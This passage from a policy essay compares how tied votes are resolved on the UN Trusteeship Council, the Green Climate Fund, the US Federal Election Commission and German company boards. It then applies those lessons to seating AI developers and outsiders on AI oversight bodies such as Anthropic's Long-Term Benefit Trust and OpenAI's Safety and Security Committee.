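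Under consensus, the equal division of seats did not change how many objections it took to block a proposal. One member could stop a proposal that the other 23 supported. In October 2018 the United States used this power to block a Chinese bid for a green development loan, according to *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019). The board also repeatedly put off policy decisions because its members could not agree.

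The argument over voting did not follow the division of seats either. When the board discussed voting reform early in 2019, representatives of vulnerable communities joined those of rich countries in calling for it so that money would flow faster, while emerging economies resisted. Any country that urgently needed a project had reason to fear a veto, but a large developing country could care more about keeping its own.

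The Green Climate Fund's board adopted a new voting procedure in July 2019, a year after a public "meltdown" at one of its meetings, according to *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* (Climate Home News). The board had a practical reason to act because the fund was about to ask governments for new contributions. The agenda also included ten projects worth a total of $266.9 million, according to *Summary Report of the 23rd Board Meeting of the Green Climate Fund* (Miranda-Balba, 2019). The talks ran past the scheduled end of the meeting, and the board adopted the procedure at three in the morning. *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019) calls the voting rule "historic" because earlier attempts had failed.

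The procedure sets out steps for seeking consensus and a way to determine that the board has exhausted them. The board can vote only after that, and some subjects are exempt. The decision, in the Green Climate Fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019), allows members to use the procedure only "as a last resort". A single country can no longer block a project, but a united group of twelve still can, because a proposal fails on a 12–12 vote.

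The procedure for confidential ballots also still required consensus. Members had to join a consensus on the result, so a member who lost the ballot could in principle refuse to join. In May 2022 the board adopted a further decision on what to do in that case, the Green Climate Fund's *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable to join consensus* (2022).

The fund's experience suggests that a body with equal groups can block proposals more easily than the Trusteeship Council could. One abstention could let a proposal through the Council, but before 2019 a single objection at the fund could block a proposal even if other members abstained.

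### The US Federal Election Commission

Congress created the Federal Election Commission in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, to enforce the law on money in federal elections. *Federal Election Commission* (Garrett, 2025) explains that the president appoints the commission's six members with the Senate's consent, and that no more than three may belong to the same party. The commission has usually had three Republicans and three Democrats. It needs four votes to open an investigation, make a rule or issue an advisory opinion, which tells a campaign how the law applies to its plans.

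If the US Federal Election Commission divides 3–3 on whether to pursue a complaint, the accused candidate or committee benefits. The commission's policy was to dismiss a case that lacked the votes to proceed, according to an opinion in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. FEC*, decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. When a complainant sued over such a dismissal, the court treated the reasons of the commissioners who had voted against proceeding as controlling. In 2018 it also held that judges generally could not review a dismissal based on the commission's discretion over which cases to pursue. Commissioners who blocked a case therefore had more power than a blocking group in the Trusteeship Council, which could only defeat a text.

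Several studies have counted the deadlocks. Ravel (2017), a Democratic commissioner at the time, measured votes in enforcement cases by the year the cases closed. *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, written by Holman and Winchester for the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives yearly figures. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that supports stricter campaign finance law, reviewed all 1,996 requests for advisory opinions from 1975 to 2018.

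| Count | What it measures | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravel | Substantive votes in closed enforcement cases | 2.9% (2006) | 30% (2016) |
| Holman and Winchester | Votes on enforcement | 0.9% (2003) | 34.2% (2019) |
| Brennan Center | Advisory requests with at least one question unanswered | 4.9% a year (1975–2007) | 24.1% a year (from 2008) |

All three counts come from critics of the deadlocks, but the commission's own data also show frequent division. *Supplemental Responses*, which the Republican commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor submitted to Congress, covers cases that closed between April 2019 and April 2023. Of 451 cases that the commission discussed in closed session, 289, or 64 percent, had at least one vote in which no position won four votes. In 64 cases, or 14 percent, every vote on the substance ended that way.

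The three commissioners argued that these figures overstate the problem because members often propose a motion they expect to lose, to put their first choice on record, and then agree on an outcome. The figures also leave out 168 cases that the commission settled on a single written vote without discussion. Including them lowers the share of cases with at least one split vote to 46.7 percent and the share with only split votes to 10.3 percent. The second figure better measures complete deadlock. It is far lower than the headline rate, but it still means that in about one case in ten the commission could agree only to close the file.

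The rise in deadlocks matters more for the comparison with the Trusteeship Council than their level in any one year. The commission had six seats and a four-vote rule in both 2003 and 2019, but the share of enforcement votes that split rose from less than 1 percent to a third. Equal numbers made deadlock possible but cannot explain why it became common. One explanation is party discipline. Donald McGahn, who joined the commission in 2008, held the Republican members together as a bloc, according to *A Democrat, Siding With the G.O.P., Is Removing Limits on Political Cash*, a 2024 New York Times report reprinted by Portside.

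According to the same report, Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat who joined in 2022, ended much of the deadlock. She repeatedly voted with the three Republicans to loosen the rules. One 4–2 decision let campaigns plan door-to-door canvassing with super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited sums. Lindenbaum said she was following the law as written. Before she arrived, Democratic commissioners had refused to close stalled cases, hoping that complainants would sue the commission for failing to act. She provided the fourth vote to close them.

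Fewer ties at the Federal Election Commission did not lead to many more investigations. The commission's *Responses to Questions from the Minority Members* (2025) shows what happened to its lawyers' recommendations in cases closed in two recent fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Investigations recommended | Approved | Settlement talks recommended | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 4 | 42 | 30 |
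| 2024 | 27 | 6 | 35 | 26 |

Commissioners approved most of the proposed settlement talks but fewer than a quarter of the proposed investigations. The totals do not separate proposals that failed on ties from those that a majority rejected. A low rate of deadlock would not by itself prove that the commission was enforcing the law vigorously.

Reformers have often proposed an odd number of commissioners for the Federal Election Commission. Bradley Smith, a former chairman, and David Keating object in the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* that this would give the president's party control over enforcement against its opponents. They also say that ties usually reflect different readings of the law, since Republican commissioners sometimes vote to clear Democrats. They say ties usually make up less than 5 percent of substantive votes but concede that the share has occasionally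 reached 20 to 30 percent. The recent counts suggest that the higher range was no longer rare by the late 2010s. Their argument about control is stronger. They point out that Trevor Potter and Adav Noti, two leading advocates of an odd number, argued in 2025 for leaving the commission unable to act rather than letting President Trump use it against opponents.

By then the commission had a more basic problem than ties, which was a shortage of members. Three left between January and April 2025, including a Democrat whom Trump dismissed and who disputed the dismissal. The remaining three could not reach four votes even if they all agreed. A fourth member left in October, leaving two Democrats. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026), the commission's chair, urged the administration and the Senate to fill the seats, writing that six would be best, "but we'll take four".

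Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December 2026 the commission had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Smith and Keating had called the lack of a quorum temporary and not particularly problematic, because the commission could enforce the law once it had enough members again. Their argument is less convincing for cases that reach the time limit first. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on 7 December. A commission of two Democrats and two Republicans could act again, but only unanimously, so each member would have the kind of veto that the Green Climate Fund abolished in 2019.

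### Who wins when the vote is even

| Board | What happens after an even vote | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship Council | A second tie defeats the proposal | Usually the supervised state |
| German company under the 1976 law | After a second tie, the chair casts two votes | The chair, normally from the shareholders' side |
| German coal or steel company | The additional member decides | A neutral person |
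| Green Climate Fund | The proposal fails | Nobody; the applicant gets no money |
| Federal Election Commission | The action fails for lack of a fourth vote | In enforcement, the accused candidate or committee |

The Green Climate Fund is closest to the Trusteeship Council in membership, since governments fill the seats on both sides and no court can readily force them to cooperate. But an administering state could carry on as before when the Council failed to agree, whereas a country that wants money from the fund cannot spend it until the board agrees. Applicants therefore have a reason to compromise that the administering states often lacked.

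A tie on the Federal Election Commission has the effect closest to that of a tie on the Council, because inaction leaves the accused where they were. But the commission's two groups are less like the Council's, because the commission may investigate candidates from either party. A Republican or Democratic commissioner who weakens enforcement in one case therefore weakens it against the other party too. On the Council, India and Guatemala had no trust territories for Belgium or Australia to examine in return.

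German company boards resemble the Council least. Their worker and shareholder members supervise a third party, the managers, and parliament decided how to break tied votes without needing either side's consent. Even so, IG Metall is asking for penalties against companies that unlawfully fail to apply the co-determination rules. The drafters of the UN Charter needed the administering states' consent, so they could not have imposed a chair's second vote or a neutral member as parliament did.

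## Seating developers and outsiders on AI oversight bodies

On an AI oversight body, the counterparts of the Trusteeship Council's two groups are stewards, who build or control an advanced AI system, and outsiders, who do neither but live with its effects. None of the four bodies in the table has a rule requiring equal numbers of each, and no government has its own seat on any of them.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do |
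|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Experts serving as individuals | Publish assessments |
| Frontier Model Forum | Representatives of AI companies | Share information and develop best practices |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Elect and remove most of the company's directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Oversee safety and delay launches |

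### Experts at the UN, companies at the Forum

The UN panel resembles the League of Nations' mandates commission more than the Trusteeship Council. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with forty members, who do not represent governments or companies. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late for governments to act. It cannot approve a model or make a company withdraw one, so disagreement among its members could at most keep a passage out of a report.

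In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments want the panel's assessments to take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. Independence from companies is a separate problem. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a Byline Times investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are weaker than a job with a developer, but a rule reserving seats for outsiders would have to specify whether they disqualify someone.

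The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023, has only representatives of AI developers on its board. Member companies appoint the board and fund the organization through fees, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. The Forum shares safety information with governments, universities and civil society groups, but none of them has a vote on its board.

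### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives outsiders more formal power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. In October 2026, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive and the Trust's chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

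These trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors through a special class of stock, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. They also have a right to advance notice of certain key board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They do not vote on whether to release a model. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so no outside body like the General Assembly chooses them.

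Anthropic's seven co-founders control a company that was to receive 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and describes the Trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. A few weeks before the filing, one of those four was empty because a director had resigned in May. That left three directors apparently elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The chief executive could break a 3–3 tie, provided he had no conflict of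 interest. The vacancy therefore removed the Trust's directors' majority and gave a steward the deciding vote, much like the chair's second vote in a large German company.

Outsiders were better placed on the board's safety and risk committee. According to the Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, its members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and loops attributes both their seats to the Trust.

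### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the committee gained the power to delay launches in 2024, it had four members, Fortune (2024) reported. The chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, has since joined, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

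None of the five is an OpenAI executive. But under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of the company whose launches they can delay, while Kolter and Christiano are only non-voting observers on that board. If the four members from 2024 still serve, company directors hold three of the committee's five votes.

Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board. The article quotes a critic, Fried, who argues that the directors are hardly more constrained than in 2023. Fried does not expect trouble from the present directors but says a governance arrangement has to work for successors "who are not as congenial".

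### Plans for new bodies

The best-known international plan of late 2026 leaves the question of seats open. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain hopes to agree it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is used for good. It does not specify which states or companies would belong to the compact, who would choose the experts, or how anyone would vote.

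Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a coalition of the willing that must overcome American reservations and pressure from technology companies. Placing colonies under trusteeship was also voluntary, and no state ever did it. If the United States stayed out, the compact's members would have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, however they divided their seats.

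Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and that their model is FINRA, the organization through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA's by-laws require more governors from the public than from the industry, so a body that copied this rule would give outsiders a majority.

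Proposals for a full international agency often use an existing organization as a model. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted it to inspect systems and restrict their deployment but did not say who should sit on its board.

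An AI agency could model its board on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, chiefly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the 13 cannot block a proposal by themselves if everyone votes, but they can block the budget, which needs two-thirds. The same arrangement for AI would guarantee seats to the countries with the most advanced developers while leaving them in the minority.

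Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964 under American leadership, worked very differently from the Trusteeship Council. Members of its board had votes in proportion to their investment, which depended on how much they used the satellites. The American member began with about 61 percent of the votes, and a later agreement capped any one member at 40 percent. Each state also had one vote in a separate assembly. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have studied Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. An AI organization that copied its voting rules would give the most votes to whoever invested most, and outsiders would have to rely on the assembly.

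### Twelve seats and a tied vote

Suppose a company wants to deploy a new system, and an oversight body's six stewards all favor deployment while its six outsiders all oppose it. As on the Trusteeship Council, nobody has a casting vote, a tied motion fails, and abstentions do not count.

When members split 6–6 on whether a company should deploy a system, the result depends on which motion they vote on. If the company needs the body's approval, the motion to approve fails and the company cannot deploy the system. If the company may deploy unless the body stops it, the motion to halt fails on the same split and the deployment goes ahead.

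| Votes for and against deployment | Approval needs a majority | A halt needs a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 6–6 | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| 6–5, one outsider abstains | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 5–6, one steward abstains | Blocked | Blocked |

The two rules give different results only when the vote is tied. Equal seats produce a tie when each group votes together, so the choice of rule could decide the most disputed cases. The Trusteeship Council worked like the version on the right, since a tie left the administering state free to continue.

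Requiring seven votes, a majority of all twelve members, would widen the difference between the two rules. If one member abstained, a 6–5 vote to approve or halt a system would fail. A system that needed approval would stay off the market, and a system that could be stopped only by a vote to halt it would go ahead, even if more members had voted the other way.

The result also depends on whether a company may vote on its own system. If it may not, the six outsiders outvote the five remaining stewards under either rule, and the two sides have equal numbers only in votes on general standards.

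The stewards might not vote together. The administering states had a common interest in avoiding precedents, but AI companies compete for customers, so a steward might vote to delay a rival's product. It might also support a dangerous product in the hope that the rival would return the favor. Outsiders could guard against a single bought or traded vote by requiring a majority within each group, or four of its six members. A proposal backed by all six stewards and one outsider would pass an ordinary vote 7–5 but fail this requirement.

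Few decisions would be a plain yes or no. Members could propose conditions, such as a limit on the system's access to the internet, and vote on each one. A condition would fail on a tied vote, and an outsider who would have approved the system with that condition might then vote no. The body could also require a company to renew its approval every six months. If the renewal vote tied, the company would have to withdraw a system people were already using, which would put pressure on the outsiders as well as the company.

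OpenAI's committee seems closer to the halt rule, because its power is to delay a launch, which can presumably proceed if the committee does nothing. In describing its structure, OpenAI does not say what happens in a tied vote, which could occur if one of the five members was absent.

### Who counts as a steward

The trusteeship agreements named the administering states, but there is no equivalent list of AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on a range of tests, all other models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company could meet that standard one year and miss it the next while still running powerful systems. The Forum also considers companies that deploy frontier models at scale, as well as those that build them.

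Investors in AI developers raise the same problem as New Zealand, which had a share in Nauru and which India called a sleeping partner. In October 2025 Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company through special voting rights. Microsoft therefore stood to profit from OpenAI's models without controlling the company. Its stake does not count if stewards are the parties that make the decisions, although Microsoft might still qualify as a steward of its own systems. If equal seats are meant to balance those who profit against those who do not, the stake counts, and so do the stakes of many smaller investors.

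People also move between the groups. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was one of Anthropic's trustees until August 2026, when he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. Everyone could see how the numbers changed when France switched sides on the Council, but a change in a person's loyalties is harder to see. A trustee who hopes for a job with the company may become more sympathetic to it long before leaving. Banning trustees from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave would probably do more to prevent this than an equal number of seats.

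Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded an independent research organization, and advises a US government center that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His experience is a good reason to want him on the committee, but it also makes "outsider" a poor description of him. A body that excluded everyone with such a history would lose many of the people best able to judge safety claims.

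### Appeals and the people affected

Outsiders on company oversight bodies have nothing like the appeal from the Trusteeship Council to the General Assembly. If Mowshowitz is right, the larger group that can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of founders and employees, so outsiders on the Trust would have to appeal to company insiders.

An international body could refer tied votes to a wider assembly of states, but its rules would also need to say whether a system could be deployed before the assembly decided. If the assembly met once a year and deployment went ahead in the meantime, an appeal might come too late to matter. If deployment had to wait, the six outsiders on a twelve-seat body could delay any product for months, even if the assembly eventually disagreed with them. A short time limit for appeals would reduce both problems but leave most governments little time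 to study a technical dispute.

Affected people have no guaranteed seats on any of the four existing bodies, just as the inhabitants of trust territories had none on the Council. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, but those people have no vote. According to Kahn, the company announced a fund in October 2026 that would hold 5 percent of its shares and might support workers who had lost their jobs to AI. Money may matter more than a seat to someone out of work, but the company's own institutions would decide who received it.

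Choosing representatives would be difficult even if developers agreed to seat them. Togolanders could in principle have elected a delegate, but the people affected by a widely used AI system live in many countries and want different things from it. A translator who has lost work and a patient who relies on a cheap medical chatbot might vote on opposite sides. Reserving seats for particular groups, such as labor unions or people harmed in past incidents, would at least make clear whom each member spoke for.

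### What outsiders are able to see

A vote on an oversight body is of limited use to a member who cannot find out what is happening inside a company. In October 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

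An outsider who had a full vote but had seen only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favorably. METR had seen the examples, although it had no vote.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is serious, and it would be stronger on a body with several stewards, because representatives of the other companies would also be members. Outsiders might have to see some evidence without the rival stewards present.

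The Trusteeship Council could check an administering state's reports against petitions and visiting missions. The nearest equivalents for AI are employees who speak up and evaluators who work inside the companies. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, wrote to the company's safety committee and two other internal bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they had before. OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a committee of outsiders loses an important source of information if employees are afraid to talk to it.

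OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives Kolter something closer to a right of inspection. He can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information the board receives about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). But he still depends on what managers choose to tell the board. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do. Such evaluators could look at the evidence before managers had selected it, provided that their terms of access let them report their findings to the body that votes.

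### Where the comparison breaks down

Trusteeship was supposed to end, whereas AI companies have no plan to hand their systems over to the people they affect. Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure, after which their special stock would disappear and the Trust would gain influence. But this would transfer control within the company's structure, not to the public.

The number of stewards may also grow. A body that seated every steward and an equal number of outsiders would have twelve members if there were six stewards and forty if there were twenty. If mergers or bankruptcies left only two stewards, it would have four. The Trusteeship Council never had more than fourteen members, and its drafting committees still did much of the work.

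Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. An oversight body could not practically count every user of such a model as a steward, but if it counted only the original developer, it would give a seat to a company that can no longer stop the system. The Charter's drafters did not have to consider thousands of parties controlling the same thing, because a trust territory could not be copied.

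Companies also have less power to refuse supervision than the colonial governments had in 1945, because a government can pass a law that binds companies on its territory. California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A legislature that can require monitors does not need to offer companies half the seats in exchange for their consent. Exchanging seats for consent looks more relevant at the international level. The countries where the leading developers are based can stay out of an agreement, as South Africa kept South-West Africa out of trusteeship, and they may want a strong position on any body before they join.

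In the 1950s the Trusteeship Council usually held two sessions a year, and a recommendation on schools or clinics could wait for the next report. Hashim and colleagues write that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. An AI oversight body that met twice a year might hold only one session before then. If its approval rule covered only public releases, a company could also use a new model in its own research without the body's approval.

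### Who should hold the votes

Equal seats make most sense when outsiders need the cooperation of those in charge and cannot compel it. An international body that writes AI safety standards is a plausible case, because companies know which tests are practical and could ignore rules they had no part in writing. If the outsiders voted together, they could block weak standards. But if developers may do as they like until a standard passes, they lose nothing from a tie, and the outsiders have to make most of the concessions. Equal numbers would be fairer to the outsiders if the most dangerous systems required approval by default, because the companies would then also have something to lose from a deadlock.

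An outsider majority suits a body that must be able to stop a developer. Companies would object that people with no responsibility for the product could block it out of excessive caution or for political reasons. They could also walk out, as Britain and the United States left the UN's Special Committee on decolonization in 1971. Leaving would gain them little where a law requires them to supply information and obey orders to halt. Anthropic's Trust is a private version of an outsider majority, and its months with a vacant board seat are a warning that a majority on paper has little effect unless someone fills the seats promptly.

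Independent experts have a different advantage. They can disagree with both companies and governments without betraying whoever sent them. They are well suited to judging whether a test was sound or a safety claim had good evidence behind it, but they have less standing to decide how much risk other people should accept in return for cheaper medicine or faster research. The UN panel avoids this problem by leaving the decision to governments, which can ignore its advice. Experts with the power to halt a deployment would need clear rules on funding and past employment, because companies would have much more reason to influence them than they do now.

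Developers can also make a case for keeping control. They understand their systems better than anyone else and can withdraw a faulty one within hours, without calling a meeting. Anthropic's filing describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. Colonial governments similarly told the Trusteeship Council that their critics misunderstood conditions in the territories, and they were sometimes right. Yet Korbak and colleagues, who worked on safety inside OpenAI, write that they relied on outside experts to work out how to deal with the risks they saw. Developer control would also leave each company to judge whether its own product was too dangerous to sell, while its rivals were free to sell theirs.
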